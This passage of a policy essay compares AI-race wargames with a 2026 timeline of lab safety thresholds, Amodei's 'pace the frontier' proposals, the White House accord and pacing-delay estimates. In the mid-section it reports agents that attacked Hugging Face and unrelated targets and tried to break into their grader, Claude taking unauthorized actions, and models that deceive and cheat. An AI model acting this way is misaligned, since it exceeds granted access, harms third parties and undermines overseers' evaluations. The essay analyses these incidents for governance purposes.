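A similar experiment could test part of the case for deterring a race by sabotage. Delaney guessed that there was a 60% chance the United States would back down if faced with serious Chinese sabotage. Researchers could give half the groups a credible threat of sabotage and the other half none, then compare how many slow their AI projects. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 30% in the share of groups that race, they would need about 40 games of each version. RAND's "Day After" games are short enough to make this possible, but RAND has used them to explore many scenarios, and Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. With only four runs, a pattern that occurs in half of all possible games has about a 6% chance of appearing in all four.

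### When the game assumes an explosion

The AI Futures exercise assumes rapid progress, which also limits what its games can show about timing. In "Optimal China," the Chinese government had about nine months to act. If progress had been a third as fast, the government would have had about 27 months, enough for an election, a serious attempt at a treaty or new chip capacity. Governments might still fail, but the game would no longer be good evidence that they would fail for lack of time.

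RAND's "Day After" games need only assume that officials may believe the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Officials could believe this even if the returns to research were too low for an intelligence explosion. In Two Moonshots, players had to respond to a Chinese plan and a company's claim, either of which could turn out to be empty, and what they did depended on whether they believed in that lasting advantage.

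False beliefs could therefore cause some of the same trouble as a real explosion. In a podcast about RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that it is dangerous to see AI as a winner-takes-all race that an intelligence explosion will decide. Because everyone is acting on expectations about the future, countries may behave unpredictably and misread one another. On this view, the willingness to sabotage LING MAO is informative even for someone who doubts that any AI could give China permanent dominance, because it shows what people may do when they think one could.

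The case for independent checks on labs also holds if no intelligence explosion is coming, and may even be stronger. A government that can't verify a company's claim to have AGI may react too late if the claim is true, or may spend heavily on a race or attack a rival needlessly if it is false. The European officials ran into this problem in a scenario about criminals misusing a model, which didn't require an intelligence explosion.

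The findings about bargaining also depend only partly on speed. A country with more compute will usually have more bargaining power, whether AI takes nine months or nine years to transform the world, though over nine years the weaker side might catch up. The tendency to attack the leader is harder to judge, because it could come from fear of a permanent loss or from the pressure of a fast-moving game. Researchers could separate the two by telling every group that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, but telling half the groups that it will take six months and the other half that it will take five years.

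## What companies and governments did in 2026

Players in RAND's exercises had two hours to respond to a scripted crisis. In 2026, real executives and officials made some of the same choices over several months, with companies and careers at stake. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, far short of the tenfold and fiftyfold research speed-ups in *AI 2027*. These choices are therefore better evidence about the early turns of the games than about their endings.

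### Thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that describes how much AI-driven research would call for extra precautions. The idea dates from 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea with METR explains that it was partly meant to make companies build safeguards sooner. If a policy treats models above some level of ability as unsafe to train without certain safeguards, a company that wants such a model has a reason to build those safeguards early.

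The policies set their thresholds in different places:

| Policy | Threshold | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Have strong security in place |
| The same framework, "Critical" | AI surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |
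| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), acceleration | AI has sped up progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Tighten security and review safety before large internal deployments |
| The same framework, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighten security further, with the same review |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | AI fits two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, or the company expects it to | Add safeguards and explain the risks publicly |

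A lab progressing three times as fast as before would have crossed the twofold thresholds at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the fivefold threshold at which OpenAI would halt. OpenAI also has a lower level that applies much earlier, at which it would have to improve security but not slow down.

OpenAI's fivefold test also requires the speed-up to last "several months". If that means three, a lab working at five times its old pace would make 15 months of ordinary progress before it met the test. The company could act sooner if it concluded that its AI had surpassed its research scientists, but experts in the shadow evaluations needed a lot of time to judge even two papers. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning because it covers a speed-up that the company expects but has not yet seen, so the decision depends on the company's own forecast.

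Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3, from February 2026, separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. This change reflects the same worry as Anthropic's later argument that a lab pausing alone would mostly change which lab leads.

### The summer's incidents

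On June 4, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic proposed a joint slowdown, saying it would slow down only if its rivals did too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidential papers for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the skeptical engineering blog Tech Trenches, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept," because some rival would always refuse. The offer makes more sense if racing is a trust dilemma, in which each lab would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, but in June no lab could check whether the others were holding back.

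In early August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government was keeping its rules private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Secret rules make it harder for a lab to tell whether its competitors are following them.

By September 1, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had paused some of its training. That day, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its own work after Claude took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where agents run. It moved about 150 product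 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave some pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features.

In Intelligence Rising, players hardly ever stopped developing more advanced AI, even after earlier advances caused problems. In 2026, however, two labs paused some of their work after accidents that did little damage, though each lab chose for itself what to pause and for how long. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had played the AI in a tabletop exercise, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

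Two Anthropic researchers resigned within about two weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Joe Benton, who worked on safety, said AI companies were underinvesting in it. Jacob Coxon said the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." Both gave their reasons openly, unlike the whistleblower in *AI 2027*.

### Amodei's call to slow down

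On September 12, a few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

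Amodei says he did not support earlier calls for a pause because nobody in 2023 would have known what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to show the behavior that researchers feared, and he compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

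His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and its safety promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

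Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, is an obvious obstacle that teams in the Intelligence Rising game did not face.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain a slower pace only if each quickly sees what the other is doing. An outside evaluator in each lab could cut the time it takes a rival to learn this from months to days, but only if the evaluators were free to report what they saw and rivals trusted them.

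#### How rivals responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier." He said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

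Musk's distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because a lab that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, so that process continues while outsiders see less of it. Google also slowed a release without announcing any slowdown in research. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reports that Google first gave its new Gemini 4 Argon model to trusted cybersecurity partners, and that chief executive Sundar Pichai promised a wider launch "as soon as we can and as safely as we can."

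The agreement between rival leaders after an accident is consistent with the games, in which a common threat sometimes united even hostile teams. But agreeing required little of the leaders, and companies in Intelligence Rising often praised safety to governments while neglecting it in their own labs. The promise about evaluators is a better test because it required action. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that it has been only partly kept. Both labs let evaluators in, but neither gave them everything an employee would see, because the labs also wanted to protect their intellectual property.

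In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar David Karpf argues that the evaluators would lack power even with full access. He accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator invited by a lab can publish a criticism or leave. That may embarrass a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but it would matter less to other companies.

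### The accord and the talks with China

President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*, his position was that regulation should not hold the United States back in its competition with China for technological leadership. He wanted the country to build data centers quickly, with financial benefits for the communities around them, and companies to take responsibility for policing their own systems.

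On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives at a White House lunch that ended in a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it asks each company that develops or deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
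- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Their companies supply much of the computing capacity that other AI developers rent, so the accord leaves out two businesses that could help monitor how labs use that capacity.

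The accord sets no penalties and no deadline. Trump called it "morally binding." Its origin helps explain why it requires so little. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests. Zuckerberg described the text as a start that the whole industry could accept. Labs calling for a slowdown, labs that are not, and their main chip supplier, Nvidia, all have to accept the text, so it will probably not limit how fast anyone can go.

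So the accord covers how carefully companies work but not how fast. In that respect it resembles the Intelligence Rising games, in which governments' policies were often too weak for the pace of AI progress. Players did better when they made an early agreement and kept extending it, which gives some reason for hope. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for governments to turn these into law. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said Congress would eventually have to legislate.

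#### What the Trump–Xi talks produced

Zuckerberg had his idea at the dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, who made a state visit to Washington in the week before the accord. Afterwards, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. All four groups of players in RAND's Robot Insurgency had wanted a private channel of this kind. A hotline could help the two governments avoid blaming each other for a machine's actions, but it does not limit either country's research.

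China's government has presented safety mainly as a way to make fast development possible. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared it to the brakes on a car, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. Later that year, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government with such a target has economic reasons to keep developing AI even if it doesn't believe in a race to superintelligence. It may also distrust American calls for restraint, especially when they come from a company about to sell shares, as the Fudan article noted in June.

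Amodei's proposals would not reassure Beijing either. He wants talks with China but says a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation (training a model on the output of another lab's model). To China, that could look like an offer to stop racing once America has secured its lead. Kwa's "Optimal China" game had the same imbalance in bargaining power.

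#### Whether America would lose its lead

Trump and Amodei both worry that China would catch up if America slowed down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this risk is smaller than it appears, because Chinese labs depend on American progress. They learn from American models' output, reuse methods that American labs have already shown to work, and train on similar data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not build on American work in these ways.

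If American labs ran at three-quarters of their usual pace for a year while Chinese labs kept to theirs, the American lead would shrink from about six months to about three. The loss would be smaller if Chinese labs also slowed because they had less to copy. But the size of the starting lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's index put it at about four months in mid-2026, in which case the same slowdown would leave about one month.

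Holding back releases could even preserve the lead over Chinese labs, which would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this would not slow capability growth, so it would help more with competition than with managing an intelligence explosion. It would also make stealing model weights more valuable, because China could no longer study those models through public releases.

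### Two proposals in November

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. According to KSL, the researchers it interviewed described significant "signs of life" that AI might soon make major contributions to model training on its own. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

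Anthropic and the committee in *AI 2027* both had close rivals, but unlike the committee, Anthropic accepted a forecast as enough to declare that it had crossed a threshold. The declaration did not visibly change Anthropic's schedule. The company had released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the day before the declaration, and its shares began trading on November 19 as planned.

Later that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He proposed that all labs agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, which companies normally avoid because secrecy protects a lead. It is therefore stronger evidence of goodwill than another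 endorsement.

However, limiting perplexity would not fully limit capability. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, so a perplexity limit would hardly have slowed it.

Labs might also cheat by making a model appear less advanced than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text worse. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures. They prefer it to requiring each lab to argue that its next model is safe, because a number is harder to manipulate than an argument.

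### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down in some respects. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, with an exemption for work on alignment, security and safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company had also held back the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new ones.

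Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a complete halt. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident that safe development is possible, and how Amodei would find out if he were wrong.

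The essay also proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside every frontier lab, and would let the government block dangerous models. To prevent AI from building its successors without human understanding, the law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted for itself.

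#### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's model to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so small because research continues while the training run is delayed. Researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help. If that model would have made research 5% faster than the current one does, the delay would set research back by about two days.

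A 14-day wait delays progress more if it applies to every new model, because the cost recurs. It also grows as progress speeds up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
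| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
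| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. At the same ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer still, because the delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait.

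These figures all come from one model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Lifland's longer-wait estimates also assume that labs apply the wait to every small improvement, starting in January 2027. A lab could weaken the rule by calling a new model a minor update, or by classifying capabilities work as safety work.

The two or three days also measure only the delay in dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the company became. Anthropic said publicly that it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Even without delaying dangerous capabilities, better protection of the weights could matter a great deal if it prevented a theft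 like the one in *AI 2027*.

#### What would slow research more

Lifland supports waiting periods but would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, but how much it would slow a lab depends on how fully the lab could make up for a shortage of chips with better researchers, which is still unresolved.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined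 to race, the project thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

### Selling shares while slowing down

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be aligned, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. New shareholders add to the pressure on Anthropic to keep up with rivals, because they bought shares expecting growth and can sell if a rival pulls ahead.

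The delay may have hurt Anthropic's market position more than it slowed AI research. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, even if AI research as a whole loses only two or three days. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is "substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

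Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced, having fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise therefore doesn't show that the delay was good for business.

According to the same post, outsiders will probably never be able to confirm the delay, because nobody else saw the original date or will see when training begins. But the post also notes that Anthropic's October 26 filing had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble, so the company probably did postpone something. If this was the delay that Amodei announced in November, Anthropic did not invent it for publicity, and it cannot have been a response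 to the threshold declared on November 10, because the company had decided on it at least two weeks earlier.

A leading lab that slows down without an agreement departs most clearly from the games. Amodei explains this with what he calls the "race to the top." When Anthropic adopts a cautious practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which gives those companies a reason to copy the practice. Altman's promise on evaluators, made the same day as Anthropic's, fits this account. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

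Anthropic's delay also differs less from what players did in the game than it first appears. A team that stops developing AI for one 30-minute round gives up months of progress. Anthropic delayed one training run while its researchers kept working, which Lifland estimates set it back by days. Players might have been just as willing to slow down if the rules had allowed such a short delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security in January. The company would then have to choose between meeting its own standards and keeping up with a rival that might already be training its next model.
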